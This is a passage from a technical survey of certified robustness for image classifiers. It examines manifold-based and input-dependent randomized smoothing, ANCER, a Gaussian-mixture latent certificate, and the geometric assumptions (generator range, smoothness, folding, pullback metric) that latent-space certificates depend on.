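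They also trained classifiers only on faces without an attribute, such as glasses, and tested them on faces that had it. The method still certified many of these photographs, though fewer than usual, with the largest drops when the missing attribute was glasses, high cheekbones or "no beard". The neighbours in this experiment also lacked the attribute. The noise around a face with glasses therefore resembles differences between faces without them, and the certificate doesn't cover adding or removing glasses.

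Neighbours are useful only if the L2 distance between images reflects how similar they are. Niazi and colleagues note that this is more plausible for aligned faces, as in CelebA, than for ordinary photographs, where moving an object to the left changes many pixels. In their tests, results were most stable with 250 to 750 neighbours. Fewer neighbours give a poor estimate of the directions, while more cover a larger and more curved part of the manifold.

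### When every input has its own noise

Shaped noise also changes what the certificate guarantees. Let g_x be the classifier that uses the noise shape computed at x. The certificate proves that

g_x(z) = g_x(x) for every z in the ellipsoid around x

But if someone submits z instead of x, the system looks up the neighbours of z and computes a new noise shape. Its answer is g_z(z), which the certificate doesn't cover. Niazi and colleagues state that they keep the noise shape fixed at x, so their mathematical claim is correct, but it applies to a different classifier for each photograph rather than to the system people would use.

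A radius certified with one noise level σ may not hold if the system uses a different σ at a nearby point. Suppose the input is a single number, and f answers "smile" between −1 and 1 and "no smile" elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 1, f answers "smile" on about 68% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.48. The point z = 0.4 is inside this radius, and with σ = 1, f answers "smile" on 64% of its noisy copies. If the system uses σ = 2 at z, that share falls to 38% and the answer changes to "no smile".

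In Randomized Manifold Smoothing, the noise shape depends only on which 500 images are nearest. If every point in the ellipsoid had the same neighbours as x, g_z and g_x would be identical and the certificate would apply to the real system, but the published algorithm doesn't check whether the neighbours are the same. Replacing even one neighbour generally tilts the 499-dimensional plane that contains the noise. Noise from two different planes almost never produces the same image, so the votes at x don't limit the votes at z. The prediction may still be stable in practice, but the smoothing theorem can't prove it.

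*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) analyses a simpler case in which the noise is equal in all directions but its level σ(x) depends on the input. It finds that σ can vary only very slightly between nearby inputs if a certificate is to hold.

High-dimensional noise has a very predictable length. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. With σ = 0.47, the length is about 26.1, and the two ranges hardly overlap. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and give a different label for each. The votes at x don't rule this out, even if z is nearly identical to x.

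The table shows how close the lower noise level must be to the higher one for any certificate to be possible, if the winning label has a probability of 99.9% at the input with the higher level:

| Images | Values per image | Smallest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.994 |

These limits apply even to inputs that are practically identical. Certifying a useful distance requires the noise levels to be closer still.

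Súkeník and colleagues offer a sound alternative. They choose a noise level σ(x) whose logarithm changes at a rate of at most s per unit of distance. At a distance R from x, the noise level must then lie between σ(x)e^(−sR) and σ(x)e^(sR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, so the certified radius is the largest R at which both pass.

With s = 0.01, for instance, moving an L2 distance of 1 can change σ by only about 1%. On digits and CIFAR-10, varying σ with the input beat constant noise at low noise levels but was generally worse at σ = 0.5. It didn't significantly change accuracy on clean images, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. They conclude that input-dependent noise levels have limited potential to improve on constant noise.

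They also object to methods that simply choose the best noise for each test image, and they include ANCER among the methods whose certificates aren't valid. ANCER, by Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, certifies ellipsoids too, but takes their shape from the classifier instead of the data. It gives every pixel value i its own noise level σ_i and certifies all changes d for which

√(d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂² + …) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

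For each image, it adjusts the noise levels to maximize the ellipsoid's volume, while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the best ball that a similar search found.

This certificate is sound for any fixed set of noise levels. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the overall classifier may not be sound, because it chooses new levels for every input. To address this, their system stores the regions it has already certified and compares each new input with them. In the reported results, it abstains if two certified regions overlap.

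The certified function is then the classifier together with its memory. Its prediction for a photograph can depend on which photographs came before, and the comparison takes longer as the memory grows. Eiras and colleagues saw few overlaps in their tests, and they recommend the method for offline uses where speed isn't critical.

The gains in certified accuracy were large. On networks trained as Cohen and colleagues had done, the share of images with a correct answer and an L2 radius of at least 0.5 was:

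| Images | Same noise for all images | Best round noise per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 56% | 59% | 70% |

The ANCER figures cover only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid. The full ellipsoids are larger but don't necessarily contain more natural images, because ANCER can gain volume by stretching them along directions in which the classifier is insensitive to noise.

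*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an argument by Anderson and Sojoudi that smoothing designed around the data distribution needs noise that varies between inputs and has a nonzero mean, which moves the input in a particular direction on average. If they are right, no single noise shape suits every image, so smoothing along the data will need a memory, slowly changing noise or some other way to connect the certificates of neighbouring inputs.

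### From a latent margin to a pixel radius

An encoder can use latent structure without either problem, since it accepts any image and can stay the same for all of them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies a classifier that encodes the image x as z = E(x) and compares z with one Gaussian distribution per class. The certified set is an L2 ball of pixel changes, so the certificate is norm-bounded even though the calculation takes place in latent space.

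Each class i has an average code μ_i, a covariance matrix Σ_i and a share π_i of the training data. Its score is

score_i(z) = −(z − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (z − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log π_i

The first term measures how far z is from the class average, allowing for the shape of the class's distribution. The other two terms adjust for the size of that distribution and for how common the class is. The classifier returns the label with the highest score.

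To find the certified radius, let m be the margin between the two highest scores. Moving the code by a distance t can reduce the gap to any other class by at most

2ct + kt²

where c limits how steeply the gap changes at z, and k ≥ 0 allows for the curvature that comes from differently shaped classes. The answer can't change while this is less than m, so the latent radius is

ρ = m / (c + √(c² + km))

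As in the 2021 smoothing method with orthogonal encoders, the pixel radius is the latent radius divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L, here measured near x:

R = ρ/L

Suppose two equally common classes have codes that form round clouds with standard deviation 1, centred 4 apart. For an image whose code is exactly at the centre of one cloud, m = 16, c = 4 and k = 0, so ρ = 16/8 = 2, the distance to the midpoint between the clouds. If L = 5, every pixel change of length up to 0.4 leaves the answer unchanged.

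This reasoning holds only with a proven upper limit on L over the whole ball of pixel changes. The 2021 method gets a limit on L from the encoder's design, whereas Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate L with CLEVER, which extrapolates from the classifier's gradients at sampled points. Underestimating L makes the radius too large. Because CLEVER provides neither a proof nor a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, the resulting radius isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

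Their encoder is based on FARE-4, a version of CLIP that its developers trained to resist adversarial attacks. They kept it fixed and trained additional layers that map each class to a roughly Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 along with the best result at each radius among the earlier methods in their comparison:

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
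|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture with encoder | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best earlier method listed | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

The 18-point lead at radius 0.5 depends heavily on the estimates of L. If the true constants were twice the estimates, every radius would halve, and the 40.5% now reported at radius 1 would apply at radius 0.5, about 20 points below the best earlier method.

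On ImageNet, the encoder method reached 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, reached 67.0% and 42.2%. DensePure took about 36 minutes per image, while the encoder method took 2.7 minutes and ordinary smoothing took 3.0.

Real codes never follow a Gaussian mixture exactly. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the true distribution of codes differs from the fitted mixture by at most ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions), certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than it would be for the mixture. The proof treats the codes that pass the certification test as a fixed set and bounds how much that set's probability can differ between the two distributions.

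For ε = 0.02, the loss is at most ten percentage points, and for ε = 2 or more the bound guarantees nothing. They report that the codes of every class passed a statistical test for Gaussian distributions, but such a test doesn't give a value for ε.

The mismatch affects the share of images with a certificate but doesn't invalidate any image's radius. The formula for ρ uses only the scores around that image's code, so it holds however the other codes are distributed. A badly fitting mixture would produce smaller margins and more wrong answers. Underestimating L is more serious because it can give an image a radius so large that adversarial examples lie within it.

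## What latent-space certificates assume about geometry

A certificate for f∘G holds for the codes it covers even if the generator G produces only noise. A verifier requires only the weights of the two networks, and latent smoothing only their outputs. Geometry matters when the certificate is used to draw conclusions about real photographs or about how large a change the classifier tolerates. Those conclusions depend on several assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

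### Real inputs in the generator's range

The range of G is the set of images it can produce. A latent certificate applies to a real photograph x only if x is in or near that range, so that G(z) ≈ x for some code z. The real variants of x must also come from codes inside the certified set.

Yuan and colleagues assume the first part and call the step from an image to its code straightforward. This step can fail if, for example, x shows a face with a scar and the generator saw hardly any scars in training. The closest generated face may then have smooth skin, and the certificate would apply to that face rather than to the one in x.

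The second part can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect. Yuan and colleagues trained generators on synthetic images of squares so that they could control how the training images varied. The generators could make only the kinds of change present in the training data, and only up to the largest change in that data. So if the digits in a training set tilt by at most 20°, a certificate for "rotation" covers tilts of up to only about 20°.

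A stronger proof can allow for a small mismatch. The verifier checks f on G(z + u) + d, rather than on G(z + u) alone, for every allowed u and every pixel change d of length up to e, which covers all images within a distance e of the generated ones. For large photographs, though, e would have to be very large. The reconstruction errors that Shaar and colleagues measured correspond to an L2 distance of about 20, while smoothing certificates on ImageNet rarely reach 3.

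To check coverage, one can collect real variants that the generator never saw and search the certified set for the closest image to each, much as Wong and Kolter did. If the search misses the closest image, it overestimates the distance and so can only understate coverage. If 3,000 randomly chosen variants all lie within e of the set, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such variants lie farther away. This bound applies only to the kinds of variant collected.

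### Smoothness and data in separate pieces

A smooth generator makes only small changes to the image when the code changes slightly. The usual form of this assumption is a Lipschitz constant L. Fawzi and colleagues use a weaker form,

||G(z) − G(z′)|| ≤ ω(||z − z′||)

where ω is an increasing function. With ω(t) = Lt this is the Lipschitz condition, but ω(0) may also be positive, which allows G to jump.

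Jumps in the generator would be useful because real data probably lie in separate pieces, and a continuous generator that produces images from two pieces must also produce images between them. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out this problem in GANs, and *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that such images occur with positive probability.

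Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how common these images must be. Suppose that the data lie on two equally common pieces a distance D apart, and that the generator produces both equally often:

1. G stretches distances by at most L, so any code for the first piece is at least D/L away from any code for the second.
2. A layer of codes at least D/L thick therefore separates the two groups, and its images lie on neither piece.
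3. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, such a layer has the least probability when it is flat and runs through the middle of the latent space. Even then, its probability is positive.

If α is the share of generated images that lie on either piece, the result is

α + (D / (L√(2π))) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)²/2) ≤ 1

With D = 5 and L = 10, α is at most about 81%, so at least 19% of the images are in the gap. With L = 27, about the value Zhang and colleagues estimated for a digit GAN, at least 7% are. If the number of pieces grows while L and D stay fixed, and the generator still covers a fixed share of the pieces, α approaches zero.

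Raising L shrinks the gap, but L may have to be enormous. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, considered data from two equally common Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart. To reproduce them exactly, a generator needs

L ≥ σ · exp(D² / (8σ²))

For σ = 1, that is 7.4 at a distance of 4 and nearly 3,000 at a distance of 8. No finite L is enough for two pieces with nothing between them.

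Generators with a moderate L and those with a very large L both weaken certificates. A moderate L fills the gap with malformed images. If a latent ball extends into the gap, the verifier has to prove the label on the malformed images it contains, and may fail even when the classifier is right about every real image. A very large L makes the latent radius converted from a pixel radius too small to be useful. With L = 3,000, a pixel radius of 0.58 gives a latent radius of about 0.0002. The proof for latent smoothing doesn't need a smooth G, but the noisy codes also land in the gap.

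Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models reproduced separate clusters well, even though the network that guides each denoising step had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. That constant describes only one step, and the map from noise to image combines many. Still, *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) points out that deterministic diffusion samplers are smooth, invertible maps. They can't split a connected set of codes into separate pieces, so thin bridges of unwanted outputs remain between the clusters. The same is true of flow matching, which trains a network to carry noise to data over a time t from 0 to 1.

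For flow matching, *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a Lipschitz bound on each step that grows like 1/(1 − t) as t approaches 1. If distances actually grew at this rate, the total stretch by time T would be 1/(1 − T), or 1,000 at T = 0.999. Such models can therefore make the bridges very thin, but the whole map then has a very large L.

Stutz and colleagues gave each class its own decoder, which removes the gaps between classes. Gaps can remain within a class, for example between 7s with and without a crossbar.

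The size of the generator's Jacobian helps locate the gaps. In experiments by Tanielian and colleagues, codes that produced images between two pieces had unusually large Jacobians, and discarding these codes improved the output of several GANs. A tester could compute the same quantity across a certified set. A large value would suggest a gap but not prove one, since the generator's output can also change quickly around valid images.

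### Folding

A generator folds its latent space if two different codes give the same image. Suppose codes lie along a line and the generator produces the same thin, upright 1 at codes 0 and 5. Near code 0 the 1 tilts as the code changes, and near code 5 it grows thicker. A certificate of radius 1 around code 0 covers tilted 1s but no thick ones, even though some thick ones are extremely close to the original image. Inverting this image might return either code, so two people with the same image, generator and classifier could certify different sets of images without either making a mistake.

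Checking the Jacobian is not enough to rule this out. If J doesn't flatten any direction at a code, then G is one-to-one in some small neighbourhood of it, but distant codes may still coincide. The circle generator of Fawzi and colleagues stretches every small step by the same factor of 2π, and yet codes 0 and 1 give the same point. (This particular fold is harmless, because the neighbours of the two codes also coincide.)

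A more direct test is to invert the same image many times from different random starting codes. Two distant codes whose images agree reveal a fold, but finding only one code does not rule out a fold, because the search may have missed others.

### Crossing a true class boundary

A latent certificate is evidence of robustness only if every image it covers has the same correct label. Otherwise, it proves that the classifier makes a mistake. For example, if the certificate guarantees that the classifier answers "5" for a set containing both real 5s and real 6s, the classifier is wrong about the 6s, and a larger certified radius is a worse result.

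The risk that a certified region includes images of another class is greatest when all classes share one latent space. Fawzi and colleagues' upper bound on latent-space robustness also applies to the correct labels, so with ten equally common digits, at least 89% of random codes are within a distance of 1 of a code whose image shows a different digit. A classifier with large certified radii at most codes must therefore be ignoring some real differences between digits.

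Choosing what the codes describe can sometimes exclude label changes. For the network that steers a car, Yuan and colleagues certified robustness only to rain and fog. They left out geometric changes such as rotation because these would also change the correct steering angle.

In other cases, people have to look at the images. If they label 300 random images from the set and find no changed label, they can be 95% confident that the label has changed for less than 1% of the set, though that small part could still contain another class. A more demanding check would use a second classifier to search the set for images that it labels differently, then show those images to people.

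### The pullback metric

A latent radius of 0.1 is informative only if a step of 0.1 means about the same thing in every direction and at every code. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, object that latent distances "lack physical units" and depend on details of the networks. They measure a step by how far it moves the image instead. For a small code change u, the image moves by about

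√(uᵀMu), with M = JᵀJ

The matrix M is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in image space back to the codes. Yuan and colleagues use the same matrix to find their directions.

Take a decoder for images with two pixels that stretches one axis:

G(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂)

Suppose a linear decoder has a diagonal Jacobian J with entries 10 and 1, so M = JᵀJ has diagonal entries 100 and 1. A latent step of 0.1 along the first axis moves the image by 1, while the same step along the second moves it by 0.1. For u = (0.06, 0.08), which also has length 0.1, the image moves by √(uᵀMu) = √(100 × 0.0036 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.61. A latent ball of radius 0.1 therefore maps to a long, thin ellipse of images.

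In most decoders, M also changes from code to code, so the length of a path is the sum of many small steps, each measured with the local M. The shortest path between two images may therefore be a curve in latent space. Arvanitidis and colleagues show a VAE's codes for 0s and 1s in which two codes on opposite sides of the class boundary look close but are farther apart along the generated surface than two codes of the same digit that look distant.

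They tested whether the new distances fit the data better by grouping the codes of handwritten digits with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. They trained one VAE on each of three sets of digits and scored how well the groups matched the true digits, with 100% for a perfect match. Replacing straight-line distances with the new ones raised the score from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9.

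JᵀJ alone may not explain these gains. The metric used by Arvanitidis and colleagues has a second term, which measures how fast the decoder's uncertainty changes. This term makes paths through regions without data very long, which helps to separate clusters. Standard VAEs estimate this uncertainty badly away from the data, so the team had to redesign that part of the decoder.

The pullback metric also converts a latent certificate into units of image change. Suppose that G stretches every small step inside a certified ball of radius ρ around z by at least a factor s. Any path of codes from z that leaves the ball has length at least ρ, so the corresponding path of images has length at least sρ. The certificate therefore covers every generated image that can be reached from G(z) by decoding a path of codes, provided the path of images is shorter than sρ. For the decoder above, s = 1 and ρ =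 0.1, so the guaranteed distance is 0.1, although the ball's image under G extends ten times as far along the first axis.

The value of s is hard to find. It is the smallest singular value of J (the least that J stretches any step of length 1) anywhere in the ball, and it is zero if the decoder ignores a latent direction. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) notes that the pullback metric is a true metric only if the decoder ignores no latent direction. For high-dimensional latent spaces, *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) computes only the largest singular values, because finding all of them takes too long. These reveal strong distortion but put no lower limit on s.

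Measuring image change in pixels also brings back the problems of pixel norms, such as the large distance they assign to an image shifted by one pixel. *Beyond Local Linearity* mentions work that replaces pixel distance with a metric based on a model of how an observer responds to images. This metric predicts which distortions people notice most and least, which is closer to what "equal changes" ought to mean.

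### Why the data cannot fix latent distances

More training data would not settle how far apart two codes should be. Take a generator G with two-dimensional codes from a standard normal distribution. Now rotate every code around the origin by an angle, in radians, of 10 times its length. In polar coordinates, the code (r, θ) moves to

(r, θ + 10r)

Each circle around the origin rotates rigidly. The normal distribution has equal density at all points on such a circle, so the rotated codes have the same distribution as before. A new generator G′ that undoes the rotation and then applies G therefore produces the same images with the same probabilities, and no set of photographs, however large, could be used to distinguish the two generators.

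The distances between codes are very different, though. The codes (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) are 0.1 apart. The first turns by 10 radians and the second by 11, so the angle between them becomes 1 radian and their distance is

√(1² + 1.1² − 2 × 1.1 × cos 1) ≈ 1.01

For the same classifier and the same two images, a certificate of radius 0.5 around the first code covers the second image if the generator is G but not if it is G′.

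Boxes in latent space depend even more on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the space by 45° preserves straight-line distances, but it moves the corner (0.3, 0.3) of a box centered at the origin to (0, 0.42), which is outside the box.

In practice, training favours some arrangements of the latent space. A network can learn a slowly varying map more easily than one that winds the latent space into a tight spiral, and a VAE's encoder usually represents each image as a distribution aligned with the latent axes. These preferences come from the model's design, so models with different designs may give different latent distances even when trained on the same data. Radii from different generators are therefore not directly comparable, but lengths under the pullback metric are, because they depend only on the images along a path and are the same for G and G′.

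### GCert's two-sided condition

Yuan and colleagues try to secure several of these assumptions at once by retraining the generator. Their goal is a constant C such that, for all pairs of codes,

(1/C) · ||z − z′|| ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · ||z − z′||

Here D is a distance between images that should reflect differences in content. The right-hand inequality is the smoothness assumption, and the left-hand one rules out folding.

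During training they pick two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a random point z_λ on the line between them, a share λ of the way along. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

||G(z_λ) − λG(z₁) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)||

(The published formula has the opposite sign on the last term, but the surrounding explanation only makes sense with the sign used here.) The penalty is zero if the image at z_λ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the images at the two endpoints.

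A penalty of zero everywhere would be undesirable, because the generator would produce an overlay of both heads halfway between one facing left and one facing right. The usual loss rewards realistic images, so training ends in a compromise between that loss and the penalty.

A low penalty also doesn't guarantee the inequality. A generator that draws the same image for every code has zero penalty but violates the left-hand side completely. The usual loss discourages such a collapse, but some latent directions may still have no effect on the image. To edit only the eyes or the mouth, Yuan and colleagues rely on directions that leave parts of the image unchanged. If a direction changes nothing in the image, the left-hand side fails along it for every C.

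Their proof starts from the claim that the penalty keeps the size of J between 1/B and A. A ReLU network has an upper limit A even without the penalty, but its size is unknown. The lower limit is too weak for the proof, because a Jacobian can be large overall and still flatten one direction, as a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 does. Even if J flattens no direction, distant codes can still map to nearby points, as the circle shows. The penalty is also an average over random codes, so a narrow region of sharp change could add very little to it.

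Measured values of C on 10,000 inputs were between 2 and 5, depending on the dataset. These values suggest that the retrained generators are fairly well behaved at typical codes. But the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on the C that holds everywhere.

#### The soundness argument

The left-hand inequality doesn't imply Yuan and colleagues' next claim, that the certified segment can't miss any altered version of the image. They reason that if it did, two different codes would have to give the same image, which the inequality rules out. But suppose images have two pixels, G(z) = (z, 0), and the real variants are (z, 0.1). With ordinary distances, the inequality holds exactly with C = 1 and no two codes share an image, yet the generator misses every real variant. The inequality relates codes to generated images and places no condition on what the generator leaves out.

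The claim holds if we define the altered versions as whatever G produces along the segment, which is how Yuan and colleagues formally define a change. The segment then covers every altered version, and the certificate is sound for generated images. ExactLine already guarantees this soundness without the inequality.

Their argument that the segment contains no unwanted images has a similar gap. They reason that an unwanted image would require a sudden jump. But if a face slowly grows older as it turns, the segment contains unwanted images without any jump.

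#### Independent directions

To exclude such changes, GCert assumes that perpendicular latent directions control independent properties. It gets these directions by decomposing JᵀJ, so the pixel changes they cause are also perpendicular, at least for small steps from z. But perpendicular pixel changes need not correspond to separate properties.

Suppose that rotating and thickening a digit cause perpendicular pixel changes of equal size. Then JᵀJ scales every direction in the plane of rotation and thickening equally, so an equal mix of the two is as good a solution as pure rotation. A certificate along the mixed direction covers digits that rotate and thicken together, but may cover no purely rotated digit except the starting one.

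#### The 10,000 geometric checks

Yuan and colleagues tested for gradual change by generating pairs of images that differed by a known amount, such as a rotation of 30°, and sampling codes on the line between each pair's codes. For every sampled image, they drew the smallest rectangle around the object and checked that the rectangle's angle was within 30° of its angle in each end image. They did the same for shifts, scaling and shearing, and all 10,000 checks passed.

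This is good evidence that the generator seldom overshoots, so a line that should cover 30° probably doesn't pass through 90°. But a generator that stayed at 0° for the first half of the line and then jumped to 30° would also pass every check, without producing any of the angles in between. The checks don't compare generated digits with real rotated ones, so they can't detect missing variants. They also don't cover changes to faces or weather, because there was no known correct answer to compare with.

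### Local flatness

Randomized Manifold Smoothing has no generator, but it assumes that the data manifold is nearly flat around x. If it is, the directions in which neighbouring images differ are the directions of the manifold, and the certified ellipsoid lies along it. Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated directions and variances approach the true ones under these conditions:

- The manifold is smooth, has m dimensions and doesn't bend too sharply. Its reach must be at least τ, which means that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A sphere of radius 1 has a reach of 1.
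- The k nearest neighbours all lie within a distance ρ of x, where ρ is a small fraction of τ.
- The neighbours spread along the manifold without extreme outliers.
- The variance along every direction of the manifold is clearly larger than the estimation error. This difference in variance between the manifold's directions and the others is the eigenvalue gap, γ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated covariance matrix is then at most

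η = C₁ρ² (√q + q) + C₂ρ³/τ, with q = (m + log(1/δ)) / k

The first part comes from having only k neighbours, and the second from the curvature of the manifold. If η is at most γ/4, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true directions is at most 2η/γ. When η = γ/4, the directions could be off by as much as 30°.

Adding neighbours reduces the first part of the error but increases ρ, which increases the second part. For n images spread regularly over the manifold, ρ grows roughly in proportion to (k/n)^(1/m). With n = 200,000 and k = 500, the neighbourhood has about 14% of the radius of the whole dataset on a three-dimensional manifold, and about 74% on a 20-dimensional one, which is hardly local. Halving the radius in 20 dimensions would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many images.

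The theorem also doesn't match the main experiments, because it assumes that the number of directions kept equals the manifold's dimension, whereas Niazi and colleagues set both m and k to 500. With these values q is above 1, so the first part of the allowed error is more than 2C₁ρ². The total variance of points within a distance ρ of x is at most ρ², so the bound guarantees nothing unless C₁ is small. The theorem gives no values for C₁ and C₂, so it can't be used to work out how many neighbours are enough.

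The smoothing certificate for the fixed noise shape at x holds no matter how curved the manifold is, but the certified ellipsoid may point partly away from the manifold and so cover unnatural images in place of natural ones.

Niazi and colleagues suggest the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of the variance, as a guide to the manifold's dimension. Another check is to measure how much of the difference between x and similar images outside the k neighbours lies outside the estimated directions. A large share would mean that the ellipsoid leaves out real variation.

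The method suits aligned faces better than ordinary photographs because aligning all faces in the same position removes much of the movement from the data, and movement makes the set of images curve. If the only white pixel in an image moves one place to the right and then one more, the two steps have the same length, but the angle between their directions in image space is 120°. The path therefore turns sharply at every step, and no neighbourhood wider than a pixel is close to flat. Soft edges make the turns gentler.

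### Assumptions and checks

The last row of the table covers the certificate by Emmanouilidis and colleagues, which uses an encoder instead of a generator. Only in this case here can a failed assumption make the certified radius itself false.

| Assumption | Method or claim that needs it | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs lie in the generator's range | Any claim about real images from latent smoothing or certified lines | Distance from unseen real variants to the certified set |
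| The generator is smooth | Converting a pixel radius to a latent one; GCert | Proven Lipschitz limit; Jacobian size, to locate gaps |
| No folding | GCert; claims about all generated images near x | Repeated inversion from different starting codes |
| The true label stays constant | Any latent certificate used as evidence of robustness | Human labels, or known labels for synthetic images |
| Equal latent steps are equal changes | Comparing latent radii across codes, directions or generators | Singular values of J; path lengths under the pullback metric |
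| Directions are independent | GCert | Measuring other properties along the certified line |
| The manifold is locally flat | Randomized Manifold Smoothing | Effective rank; fit to images outside the neighbourhood |
| The encoder's stretch has a known limit | Gaussian mixture certificate | A proven limit in place of the CLEVER estimate |
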